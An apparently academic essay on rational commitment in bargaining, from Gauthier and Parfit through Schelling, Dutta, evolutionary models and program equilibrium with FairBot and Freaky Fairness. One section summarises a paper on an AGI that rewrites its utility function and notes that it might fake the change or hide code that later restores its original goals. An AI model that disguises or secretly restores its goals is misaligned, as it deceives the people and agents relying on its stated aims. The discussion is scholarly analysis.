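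But if the tenth game is for 100,000 and the offer is 1,000, refusing leaves Ben with 450, and without the policy he would have had 1,009. Gauthier accepts that no rational policy can include a threat that would cost more to carry out than the whole policy brings in. With these numbers, Ben stops being fair once the stakes exceed 44,100, and a proposer who can work this out will offer him 1 percent of any larger sum.

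### Rational irrationality

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, denies that an act is ever rational just because it was rational to acquire the disposition behind it. He imagines two people on a desert island. One always carries out his threats, and has enslaved the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The slave can free himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats, since nobody gains by threatening such a person. He does so. Then the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave's new disposition leads him to refuse, although he knows that refusing will kill him.

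Gauthier at first accepted that refusing would be rational. He later argued that an agent need not stick to a disposition that has turned out to make its life worse. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the disposition once saved the man's life, and on balance he is still better off for having acquired it. A rescue party has just landed, and he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should die rather than hand it over. The test for policies has the same result, because without the policy he would have died sooner.

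Gauthier could weaken his claim further and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it still benefits the agent. But then, as Parfit points out, he could no longer argue that keeping promises is rational. Being trustworthy benefits the farmer while he is asking for help, but stops benefiting him once the neighbour has finished. Similarly, being fair benefits Ben only until the proposer has chosen an offer.

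In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, which is rational because no threat can then move him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug and already knows he is insane, so the burning achieves nothing. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that the burning is rational merely because it was rational to take the drug.

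He thinks only the disposition does any good, and the acts are its unwelcome side effects. Ben's disposition to refuse gets him offers of 50, and actually refusing 1 adds nothing. Gauthier replies that this wrongly treats actions like beliefs. A useful belief can be false, because truth doesn't depend on how people reach their beliefs. He thinks there is no comparable independent standard for single acts, so the rational way to deliberate is whichever one best serves the agent's aim. It seems to him that an account has gone wrong somewhere if rational people must outwit their own rationality to get what they want.

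Parfit doesn't regard this as a defect, because any kind of irrationality can be rewarded. His examples are convincing against the general inference, and Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, also denies that drinking the toxin becomes rational because intending to drink it was. But the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Parfit agrees that a self-interested agent should acquire the disposition if it can. He denies only that Ben's refusal is rational when the low offer comes.

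### Resolute choice and regret

The philosopher Edward McClennen, who also thinks a rational agent could drink the toxin, contrasts two ways of planning. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and adopts only plans it expects to carry out, paying for outside constraints where necessary. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and follows it because it has adopted it. Suppose the friend who holds Ben's deposit charges a fee of 5. If Ben is sophisticated, he pays the fee and ends up with 45. If he is resolute and others can see it, he gets the full 50. McClennen's *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) makes a similar point about whole societies. When everyone would gain by treating rules as real constraints, people who treat them as mere advice must settle for a worse outcome.

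This is a good argument for being resolute, but it compares the two ways of planning before anyone has made an offer. Once Ben has been offered 1, he can no longer get the 50 that made the plan attractive, so the comparison gives him no new reason to refuse.

Michael Bratman looks for a position between sophisticated and resolute choice. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1999) starts from the fact that people have too little time to keep rethinking their plans and need to be able to predict what they will do. *Strength of Will* (Holton 2009) sets out the principle that causes the trouble, which is that an agent shouldn't form an intention it already believes it should abandon when the time comes. Sophisticated and resolute choosers both respect this principle, but sophisticated choosers give in to temptation, while resolute ones resemble machines locked into their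 plans.

Bratman solves this by adding a condition about regret. An agent should stick to its plan only if, at the end, it would be glad to have done so and would regret having given up. A dieter who resists a cake usually meets this condition. Anna doesn't, because once she has the money she won't regret having left the toxin alone. Ben doesn't either, because sticking to his plan would leave him with 0 instead of 1.

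Holton's example of Yuri suggests that the condition is too strict. Yuri loves two women and vows lifelong commitment to whichever he is with. He clearly ought to stick to one of them, but he will regret neither choice if he is contented by nature and both if he is discontented.

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, also allows that good habits can justify not reconsidering a plan. Ben might sensibly turn down low offers out of habit. But Bratman limits this defence to cases where the agent doesn't deliberate, because he wants to avoid worshipping rules for their own sake. If Ben deliberates and sees that refusing gains him nothing, the defence no longer applies.

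### What self-modification changes

All these arguments concern an agent that can still choose whichever act serves it better when the offer arrives. An agent that has rewritten itself no longer decides that way. Parfit may be right that refusing a low offer is irrational by the agent's old standard, but the agent no longer uses that standard, so its behaviour doesn't depend on whether he is right. Only the decision to adopt the new procedure needs defending, and the agent makes that decision by the old standard, at a time when adopting the procedure is in its interest. Kavka's contract forbids hypnotists, but in most bargaining nothing stops an agent from changing itself by whatever means it has, so his obstacle disappears too.

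The drawback is that the agent can't make exceptions later. The man on the island would have been better off ignoring all threats except those that would kill him. But his enemy could then have kept making those threats, so the exception would have destroyed most of the disposition's value.

Mistakes also become harder to correct. Suppose the buyer in the used-car example, who values the car at $8,000, believes the seller values it at $5,000 and rewrites himself to pay no more than $6,500. If the seller actually values it at $7,000, they could both gain from a sale at $7,500, but the buyer will refuse every price the seller would accept. He could have left himself free to revise his estimate, but then every seller would have a reason to claim to value the car at $7,000.

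Some proposers also can't respond to the commitment, because they don't know about it or made their offers before it existed. Suppose the proposers who can respond offer 50 to a fair agent and 1 to a flexible one. If the rest offer 1 to everyone, a fair agent that insists on 50 loses only 1 each time it refuses them, and it earns more than a flexible one as long as more than 2 percent of proposers respond. If the rest offer 40 out of habit, the fair agent loses 40 each time, and it earns more only if more than about 45 percent respond.

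### Agents that need no rewriting

How much an agent gains by rewriting itself depends on whether others model it before or after the change. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a game in which each of 20 players can either add $2 to every other player's payoff or add $5 to their own. If all cooperate, each gets $38, and if all take the $5, each gets only $5. Suppose one player learns that the other 19 will be exact copies of her, made tonight. If she follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it causes, she should hypnotise herself today into cooperating tomorrow, because the copies will inherit the change. If the copies were made yesterday, hypnosis can't affect them, so causal decision theory gives her no reason to do it.

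Other decision theorists think a rational agent needs no hypnosis in either case. Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure that may run in several places at once, such as in an agent, in its copies and in someone's accurate prediction of the agent. Under this theory, the agent should choose the output with the best results across all those places. Exact copies will all do the same thing, so each should cooperate, no matter when the copies were made.

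Updateless decision theory applies a similar idea to information. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it saw any evidence, whatever it learns later. In Oesterheld's example, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains the agent nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. It still responds to evidence, because its policy can specify different acts for different observations.

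Suppose proposers judge Ben's policy correctly nine times in ten, offering 50 if they think he refuses low offers and 1 if they think he doesn't. A policy of refusing low offers earns him 45 on average, and a policy of accepting everything earns 5.9. If Ben is updateless, he refuses an offer of 1 without having hypnotised himself or deposited any money. He was already disposed to refuse, so even a proposer who studied him years ago could have predicted the refusal. He can also accept low offers from people whose behaviour doesn't depend on his policy, if he can tell who they are.

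Whether this refusal is rational is still disputed. The updateless view is close to the one Gauthier gave up in 1994, when he decided that an agent shouldn't persist in a plan it now knows is failing. Oesterheld defends updatelessness mainly by arguing that an agent would have committed to it beforehand. Parfit could reply that this shows only that it is good to be an updateless agent. Oesterheld mentions other justifications but considers them less well established.

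Even if the updateless view is correct, the best policy may not be fair. An updateless agent adopts the policy with the highest expected payoff, which depends on how other people respond. If a flexible proposer can read Ben's policy, refusing everything below 99 will get Ben 99. If the proposer has irrevocably decided to keep 70, Ben's best policy is to accept 30. Insisting on half is best against a proposer who would rather have no deal than give more than half.

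Oesterheld argues that agents who think alike can't each favour themselves. If a player called Dennis adopts the rule that everyone cooperates except Dennis, the same reasoning would lead a player called Dana to exempt herself, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody cooperates. In the demand game, two such players who each insist on 99 get nothing. But the argument requires the players' decisions to be closely linked, which Oesterheld thinks is rarely true of agents on Earth. If Ben expects the other side to give in, his best policy is to demand 99.

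## Why commit to a fair share and not to a larger one

If the other side will give in, Ben gains more by refusing any offer below 8 out of 10 than by refusing any offer below 5. So a self-interested agent that is going to rewrite itself anyway needs a reason to demand only half.

### The power to bind oneself

The idea that a bargainer can gain power by limiting its own options goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). When many agreements would leave both parties better off, each would accept less than it is asking for rather than get nothing, and each knows this about the other. Whatever they agree on, at least one of them would have conceded more. Schelling concludes that the outcome depends on tactics, and that one of the most effective is to visibly and irreversibly give up the ability to concede more.

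Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller won't believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit, because he would pay up to $20,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, so a seller who can see the bet must accept $16,000 or keep the house. If the seller accepts, the buyer gains $4,000 and doesn't have to pay the $5,000.

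The seller's one way out is to offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party would get nothing from a sale at that price, so it has a reason to agree. The friend who holds Ben's deposit could receive the same kind of offer. An agent that has changed its own decision procedure avoids this problem, because nobody else can release it.

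Schelling finds the same tactic in ordinary negotiations. Union leaders who want a wage of $2 and expect the employer to offer $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would come back with much less than $2. The leaders then can't accept less without risking their jobs.

The tactic does not favour an equal split. In an imaginary culture where the words "cross my heart" make any offer binding, whoever makes the first offer can claim almost the whole surplus. But both sides may be able to commit without knowing what the other has done. If they bargain by letter, the buyer may sign a binding offer of $16,000 while the seller's binding demand for $19,000 is in the post. Neither can then change their price, so they lose a sale that would have benefited both.

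### When two commitments collide

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) turned this danger into a formal model, which Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (2011) describes and simplifies. Two bargainers state their demands simultaneously. If the demands add up to more than the total, each bargainer privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. In the simplified version, this loss is either zero or more than the whole amount at stake, so each bargainer is either free to back down or stuck with its demand.

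One might expect deadlock mainly when commitments are likely to hold, but Crawford found the opposite. Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing 10, each has a one-in-five chance of being stuck, and both plan to claim 5. Anna considers claiming 6 instead:

| Who is stuck | Probability | Anna gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both back down and share the 1 left over) | 64% | 5.5 |
| Only Anna | 16% | 6 |
| Only Ben | 16% | 5 |
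| Both | 4% | 0 |

Claiming 6 earns Anna 5.28 on average, so she does better than by claiming 5. The same is true for Ben, so claims of 5 and 5 are not an equilibrium. The larger claim is tempting because, when commitments are unreliable, it seldom leads to deadlock. Dutta proves that when the chance of being stuck is below one half, no pair of compatible claims is an equilibrium, so there is always some risk of deadlock. If Anna and Ben were each stuck 60 percent of the time, claiming 6 would earn her only 3.52 on average, and she would do better to claim 5.

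This result depends on costs being all or nothing. Dutta also considers costs of any size, which both parties can observe almost exactly before they decide whether to back down. If both face the same cost, no equilibrium involves deadlock. A greedier demand offers the other side less, so it gives that side less reason to back down.

### The division that costly retreat leads to

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) uses this effect to predict how the parties will divide the surplus. They again make their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party can stick to its demand or accept the other's offer, with a penalty for accepting that grows with the size of the concession. If both stick, they try again in the next round, though both would rather have their money sooner.

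An 8/2 division of 10 units doesn't last. Suppose Anna expects 8 and Ben expects 2, now or in any later round. Whoever backs down takes a penalty of 9 for every unit conceded, and a payoff in the next round is worth 90 percent of the same payoff now. If Ben raises his claim to 2.05, the claims exceed the total by 0.05, so the penalty for backing down is 0.45. Ben would get 2 − 0.45 = 1.55 by backing down, but waiting for 2 in the next round is worth 1.8, so he holds out. Anna would get 7.95 − 0.45 = 7.5 by backing down, while waiting for 8 is worth only 7.2, so she gives in. At 5/5, Ben can't do this, because any increase large enough to make him hold out is too large for Anna to accept.

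With these numbers, each party's share must lie between 4.74 and 5.26. As backing down becomes more expensive, the range narrows to a single division, at which

Anna's utility / Ben's utility = γ(1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A).

Here γ is Anna's cost of backing down divided by Ben's, and each δ is the value of a unit of utility received one round later, so a more patient party has a higher δ. If Anna and Ben are equally patient and have the same costs of backing down, they get equal utilities, which is the egalitarian solution. The result assumes they know each other well enough to avoid any outcome that both would want to replace.

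Dutta's theory explains why equally placed bargainers won't settle on 8/2, but it doesn't show that commitments to a fair share are better than other commitments. If Anna's penalty for backing down is twice Ben's, and they are otherwise alike, she gets 6.67 of the 10. So a party that can raise its own penalty still has a reason to do so.

The kind of commitment also affects which standard of fairness the outcome satisfies. Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing 100 chips, each worth $3 to her and $1 to him. In Dutta's theory, if they are equally patient and have the same costs, she gets 25 chips and he gets 75, so each gets $75. Nash's solution would give them 50 chips each. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, reaches Nash's solution by assuming that attempts to commit almost always fail, and that two parties who are free to compromise meet halfway between their proposals. Tatur points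 out that Crawford's model can't determine which standard the outcome satisfies, because it takes the compromise division as given.

Equal shares can emerge even without binding commitments. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models a negotiation in which each side chooses how tough to be. Toughness brings a larger share but makes the talks more likely to fail. The side with the larger share has more to lose from failure, so it has less reason to be tough, and this pushes the shares towards half. But in the paper's simplest example the talks fail half the time, so each side averages only 2.5 out of 10, while two fair agents who claim 5 each would get 5.

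### Fair, flexible and greedy agents in one population

An agent choosing a disposition also needs to know whom it is likely to meet. Suppose agents meet at random to divide 10, and each can see how the other decides. A fair agent claims 5 and refuses anything less, a greedy agent claims 8 and refuses anything less, and a flexible agent makes the best reply to either. Two flexible agents split the 10 equally. Let x, f and g be the proportions of flexible, fair and greedy agents in the population.

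| | Against flexible | Against fair | Against greedy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5(x + f) + 2g |
| Fair | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5(x + f) |
| Greedy | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8x |

Fair agents earn more than greedy ones when 5(x + f) > 8x, which simplifies to 5f > 3x. So if everyone is fair or flexible, greedy newcomers will do worse than the rest as long as more than three-eighths of the population is fair.

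But flexible agents earn 2g more than fair ones, where g is the proportion of greedy agents, so they never do worse. In a population that is 50 percent flexible, 40 percent fair and 10 percent greedy, flexible agents earn 4.7, fair agents 4.5 and greedy agents 4. The fair agents make greed unprofitable by refusing greedy demands, and the flexible agents benefit without refusing anything. This is the free-rider objection that Kraus and Coleman raised against Gauthier.

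If there are no fair agents, greedy agents earn more than flexible ones until they make up 60 percent of the population, when both types earn 3.2. The population then loses more than a third of the possible gains, because greedy agents get nothing when they meet each other. A lone fair agent would earn 2, since it would reach agreement only with the 40 percent who are flexible. It would do better if it could find other fair agents and deal only with them, as Frank's honest people do by reading emotional signs.

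### Which types survive

Ellingsen's *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1997) models which ways of bargaining spread when successful ones become more common. Obstinate agents make the same demand of everyone, while flexible agents (called "sophisticated" in the paper) adapt their demand to the one they expect from the other side. Agents can recognise each other's strategies. When everyone knows how much there is to divide, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only stable outcome is an equal split.

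*How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) reports that in the stable populations of Ellingsen's model, more than half of the agents insist on exactly half and the rest are flexible. The threshold is higher than three-eighths because a greedy newcomer may demand all 10. It gets 10 from every flexible agent, so it earns less than 5 on average only if fewer than half the agents are flexible.

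These populations are stable only in the sense that no small group of newcomers can do better than the existing agents. Nothing stops flexible agents from gradually replacing fair ones, because both earn 5 as long as nobody is greedy. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents over 50,000 rounds to test how much this matters. Agents could choose any of eleven fixed demands, from nothing to everything, or be flexible. They sometimes copied more successful agents and occasionally switched to a random strategy.

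When Dawid and Dermietzel left out the flexible strategy, almost everyone soon demanded half and kept doing so. When they included it, the equal split repeatedly broke down. It lasted until about halfway through a typical run. By then many fair agents had become flexible, which made no visible difference because every bargain still ended in an equal split. Then a few agents who demanded everything appeared by chance. They did so well against the flexible agents that others copied them, until nearly every meeting ended in disagreement. The equal split took almost 10,000 rounds to return.

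How much the population loses this way depends on how its members learn. In one comparison, agents who copied the best of five others earned 2.97 on average, while agents who copied the best of all 100 earned 4.6. Dawid and Dermietzel suggest that rapid copying helps because flexible agents have less time to accumulate unnoticed and the population recovers faster after a breakdown.

Uncertainty about the amount to be divided also weakens the equal split. Ellingsen finds that with enough uncertainty, flexible and greedy agents coexist and some meetings end in conflict. Two agents with fixed claims of 5 each get nothing if there turns out to be only 9 to divide, whereas a flexible agent facing one of them would take the remaining 4. A fair agent could claim half of whatever there is, but the two sides would then need to agree on how much there is.

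The case for half also depends on everyone facing the same situation. Half is the largest claim two people can both make without conflict, so it is the largest that everyone in a single population can make. But landlords bargain with tenants and not with other landlords, so all landlords could insist on 8 and all tenants could accept 2 without deadlock. Dawid and Dermietzel cite work by the economist Peyton Young in which two groups learn from past bargains and occasionally make mistakes. In the long run they settle on a version of Nash's solution that favours the group whose members can observe more past bargains. The split is equal if the two groups are alike in every respect.

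### Changing what others demand

Being fair benefits an agent only when it changes what others demand. The greedy agents in the population example claim 8 even from fair agents, so a fair agent only loses by refusing them. But a partner that chose its demand after seeing which kind of agent it faced would claim 8 from a flexible agent and only 5 from a fair one.

A partner who adapts in this way would also give in to a greedy agent and leave it 8. Greed fails only against partners who refuse. Suppose a fraction s of an agent's potential partners are fair and the rest adapt to whomever they meet. A fair agent then earns 5 from everyone, a flexible agent earns 2 + 3s on average, and a greedy agent earns 8(1 − s). If nobody else is fair, greed is the best choice. If half of them are, a fair agent earns 5, a greedy one 4 and a flexible one 3.5. Fairness beats greed when s is above three-eighths,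 the same threshold as before, but the free-rider problem no longer arises, because flexible agents earn less than fair ones unless every partner is fair.

This advantage disappears if partners can't see how an agent decides. In a population that mostly refuses low offers, a flexible agent then also receives offers of 5, and it can accept the occasional offer of 2 that a fair agent would turn down.

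Reputation can make refusal worthwhile for a flexible agent without any change in how it decides. Suppose Ben is offered 2 and will play once more, with someone who will offer him 5, or only 2 if they find out that he accepted 2 this time. If he accepts, he gains 2 now but loses 3 later if the next player finds out, so he should refuse if the chance of that is above two-thirds.

Responders may also keep refusing low offers because they lose little by it. A responder who mistakenly refuses an offer of 1 out of 100 loses 1, while the proposer loses 99, so responders have less reason to learn from their mistakes. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) show that when responders make more mistakes than proposers for this reason, learning readily leads to equilibria that backward induction would rule out. *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game* (van Schoor, 2025) reports that existing models have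 stable equilibria in which proposers offer nearly equal shares and responders refuse low offers. A population's refusal of low offers is therefore weak evidence that any individual gains from being disposed to refuse them.

### What people do when they can commit

If people refuse low offers mainly as a bargaining tactic, they should demand more when they get a better tactic. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested what responders do when they have a better one. Pairs divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder got nothing, so the surplus from agreeing was 10. Participants played repeatedly but never met the same partner twice, so they had little reason to protect a reputation.

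In the ordinary ultimatum game, responders chose the least they would accept, but proposers couldn't see this minimum before making an offer. In a second version, the responder's minimum was binding and the proposer saw it first. A self-interested responder should then demand 10 and leave the proposer with 2, the same amount the proposer would get if they disagreed. In a third version, both players could make binding demands at the same time.

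When only responders could commit, they demanded about half or a little more. They were less greedy than proposers in the ordinary game, even though their incentives were equivalent. When both sides could commit, responders stayed even closer to half. Proposers also committed to half, although they could have done at least as well by waiting to see the responder's demand and taking the rest. In the later rounds, almost every pair reached agreement when commitment was possible, while refusals remained common in the ordinary game.

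These responders had the power to take nearly everything and didn't use it, which is hard to explain if they cared only about money. They may have feared that proposers would reject a greedy demand out of anger, but proposers in the ordinary game faced a similar risk and still asked for more. Chlaß and Miettinen think the best explanations are reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities. If so, the responders acted on fair preferences and didn't need a strategic reason to stop at half.

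Other experiments that Chlaß and Miettinen describe show that commitments do influence people. Fershtman and Gneezy let one side bargain through a delegate whose incentives the other side could see, and this helped whichever side had the delegate. Chen and colleagues let responders choose both the least they would accept and how much it would cost them to back down. Proposers conceded more when backing down would cost responders more than they could gain from it, yet many responders chose a cost low enough that they could profit by backing down.

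### Rewriting a utility function

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers whether an artificial general intelligence, a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a human's, would change its goals in order to bargain better. One common argument is that such a machine would protect its goals. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result, and would usually keep the old one.

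Miller and colleagues argue that a machine may have reason to rewrite its utility function when other agents are powerful enough to matter. It would do so if it expected to do better by its old standard, which is likely only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see what it wants. It can't always get the same benefit by keeping its old goals and acting differently. Like Gauthier's farmer, it would have no reason to keep a promise after getting the help it wanted, unless it had made itself averse to breaking promises.

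In one bargaining example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has rewritten itself to suffer an enormous loss of utility from getting less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both have rewritten themselves this way, they get nothing. Each now prefers no deal to $79, but refusing still costs it money by its original standard.

Miller and colleagues don't say which rewrite would be best for bargaining, because they think too little is known about the negotiations such a machine would face. In the population example, where partners either give in to any demand or refuse less than half, the answer depends on how common each type is. A tough rewrite that insists on $80 earns more than a fair one that insists on $50 only if more than 62.5 percent of partners give in. Partners who have made either rewrite refuse a demand for $80, so the tough rewrite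 becomes less attractive as rewriting spreads. Two fair agents still get $50 each when they meet.

This doesn't guarantee that fair rewrites will win. Miller and colleagues describe an equilibrium between "Aggressive" and "Passive" utility functions, in which Aggressive agents do well against Passive ones but badly against each other. This equilibrium resembles the population of greedy and flexible agents who earn 3.2 each, where a lone fair agent earns only 2. An agent should make itself tough if it expects to be the only one able to rewrite itself, and fair if it expects many partners to refuse unfair terms.

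An agent that rewrites itself to be fair also needs a definition of what to refuse. Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine could make itself a poor target for blackmail by making itself strongly averse to giving in. But they find it hard to distinguish blackmail from an opponent's demand for $80, a reasonable demand for $50, or a barista's refusal to hand over a coffee until paid $3.95. An agent that refused every firm demand couldn't buy the coffee or reach a deal with a fair agent.

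Like the cheats who threaten Gauthier's argument, the machine would do better still if it could fake the change. It might also make a real change but hide a program that later restores its original goals. Miller and colleagues suggest that the machine could reassure others by showing them its code, or by letting a trusted program inspect the code and report only its utility function. An agent that has really become fair would then benefit from making its code easy to check.

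## Self-modification as the choice of a program others can read

Suppose every agent could read every other agent's decision procedure in full. Agents wouldn't have to judge a stranger's disposition from a blush or a reputation, and they couldn't fake their own. Game theorists model this case by having each player submit a computer program to play for them. Each program receives the others' code as input and outputs a move. The players submit their programs at the same time and can't change them afterwards. In this model, a selfish agent turns itself into a fair one by submitting a fair program, so the question is whether a selfish player would do that.

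Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the standard formulation of the choice of a program that others can read. In a program equilibrium, players submit programs that read each other's code, and no player would gain by submitting a different one. The programs form a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs, but the moves they make need not be an equilibrium of the original game.

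### A program that cooperates with its copies

Tennenholtz's main example is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to itself and otherwise cheats. This is possible because a computer can treat a program either as instructions to follow or as text to compare. If Anna and Ben both submit the program, the texts match and each gets 2/3. If Ben submits anything else, Anna's program cheats and he gets at most 1/3, so neither gains by switching.

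This solves some of the problems with Gauthier's theory. Comparing two texts requires no prior idea of what a constrained maximiser is, so it avoids the circularity that Smith objected to. The program also avoids a problem with conditional promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. If two people each promise to do whatever the other does, the promises don't determine whether they both cooperate or both cheat. A program that responds to the other side's code, and not to its move, always produces a definite answer.

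But it is also an equilibrium for both owners to submit programs that always cheat, because no program gets its owner more than 1/3 against one that always cheats. As in Gauthier's argument, an owner has a reason to submit the cooperative program only if the other owner is likely to submit it too.

Copy-checking is also brittle. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that two such programs will cheat each other if one contains an extra comment that doesn't affect what it does, or if one is in C++ and the other in Python. An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all beforehand. The owners could also agree on a text in advance, but Oesterheld told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 interview, that this is difficult when people write complicated programs independently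 and at different times.

### Cooperation without copies

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise cheats. Nobody can exploit FairBot, provided its proof system proves only true statements.

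Two FairBots will cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it does so itself, so one might expect both to fail to find one and then cheat. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The two programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Let the statement be that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this from the code alone. By Löb's theorem it can then prove that both cooperate, so each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates.

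Critch showed that this still works if the programs search only for proofs up to a sufficiently large length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since written the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Programs can also run each other instead of relying on proofs. Two programs that each began by running the other would never finish, but Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a simple program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 1 percent. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, they stop after about a hundred nested simulations on average, and both cooperate. A program that always cheats earns 0.34 against this one, barely more than the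 1/3 it would get against another program that always cheats. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that programs of this kind treat any two opponents that act alike in the same way, so an extra comment in the code no longer matters.

A selfish owner might still find FairBot too generous because, like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, it cooperates even with unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, before cooperating, that its opponent would cheat a program that always cheats. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself but exploits unconditional cooperators, much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator.

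Oesterheld gives one reason to be careful about exploiting unconditional cooperators. An owner might choose at random between submitting an unconditional cooperator and submitting a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with unconditional cooperators. A program that exploits the first kind would then lose the cooperation of the second. This protects unconditional cooperators only if somebody submits the second kind.

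### An algorithm for fair division

The Prisoner's Dilemma offers one obvious way to cooperate, so these programs don't have to decide how to divide a surplus. In 2009 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong who writes as cousin_it proposed an algorithm that does. It applies to games with any number of players, provided they can pay each other in money that they all value alike. He called it Freaky Fairness, and a later post, *Freaky unfairness*, sets out its steps:

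1. For every group of players, calculate its security value, which is the largest total the group can guarantee itself whatever everyone else does.
2. Sort the other players into friends, whose programs are exact copies of this one, and enemies, who submitted anything else.
3. If there are no enemies, play your part in the outcome with the largest total payoff. Then make whatever payments are needed to give everyone their Shapley value.
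4. If there are enemies, play your part in holding their total payoff down to their security value.

The Shapley value gives each player the average amount by which their arrival raises the group's security value, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. *Understanding Shapley Values with Venn Diagrams* lists four properties that no other rule combines. The Shapley value shares out exactly the total available, treats players in identical positions equally, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and, when two games are combined, gives each player the sum of their shares in the separate games.

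With two players, the Shapley value gives each their security value plus half the surplus. Suppose Anna can guarantee herself 3 and Ben can guarantee himself 2, and together they can get 9. The surplus is 4, so Anna gets 5 and Ben gets 4. If Ben submits any other program, Anna's will hold him to 2.

Cousin_it thought he had proved that no group of players could gain by abandoning the algorithm together. The players who kept it would hold the group to its security value, and the Shapley value already gave the group at least that much. A correct proof would have been a strong argument for becoming fair. A selfish owner who expected everyone else to submit Freaky Fairness would have submitted it too. The owner would also have lost nothing by being fair, because nobody would have had a reason to trigger the punishment in step 4.

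### Two players against the third

In *Freaky unfairness*, the forum member benelliott used a three-player game to show that the proof was wrong. Each player nominates one player, possibly themselves. Anyone with at least two nominations wins $300, and if each player gets one, nobody wins anything.

A player acting alone can't guarantee themselves anything. Any two players can guarantee themselves $300 by both nominating the same one of them and sharing the prize, and all three together can't get more. So when the players join a group one at a time, the second to join always raises its security value from $0 to $300. Each player comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each player's Shapley value is $100.

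If everyone submits Freaky Fairness, the programs nominate one player, who then pays $100 to each of the others. If one player submits something else, the remaining two share the $300 and the deviator gets nothing. But if two players deviate, they can nominate one of themselves and take $150 each, whatever the third program does. Cousin_it had assumed that the Shapley value gives every group at least its security value, but here it gives each pair $200 when the pair could have $300.

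Sharing the money differently wouldn't help, because the three shares would have to add up to at least $450 to give every pair at least $300. Game theorists use the term core for the set of divisions that give every group at least its security value, and in this game the core is empty. Whatever programs the players submit, some pair will get less than $300 and could do better by submitting different programs together. So no program, fair or otherwise, can resist every coalition in this game. Cousin_it accepted the correction.

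Everyone submitting Freaky Fairness is still an ordinary equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone gets no more than their own security value, and the Shapley value is never less than that. The algorithm also resists deviations by coalitions whenever the Shapley division lies in the core.

In some games the core excludes the Shapley value but contains other divisions, and benelliott suggests modifying the algorithm to use one of those. But the result may be hard to call fair. Suppose the used car that is worth $5,000 to its seller now has two possible buyers, each of whom values it at $8,000. The Shapley value gives the seller $2,000 of the $3,000 surplus and each buyer $500. The seller and one buyer then get $2,500 between them, but they could get $3,000 by leaving out the other buyer. The only division that no group can improve on by itself gives the seller the entire surplus.

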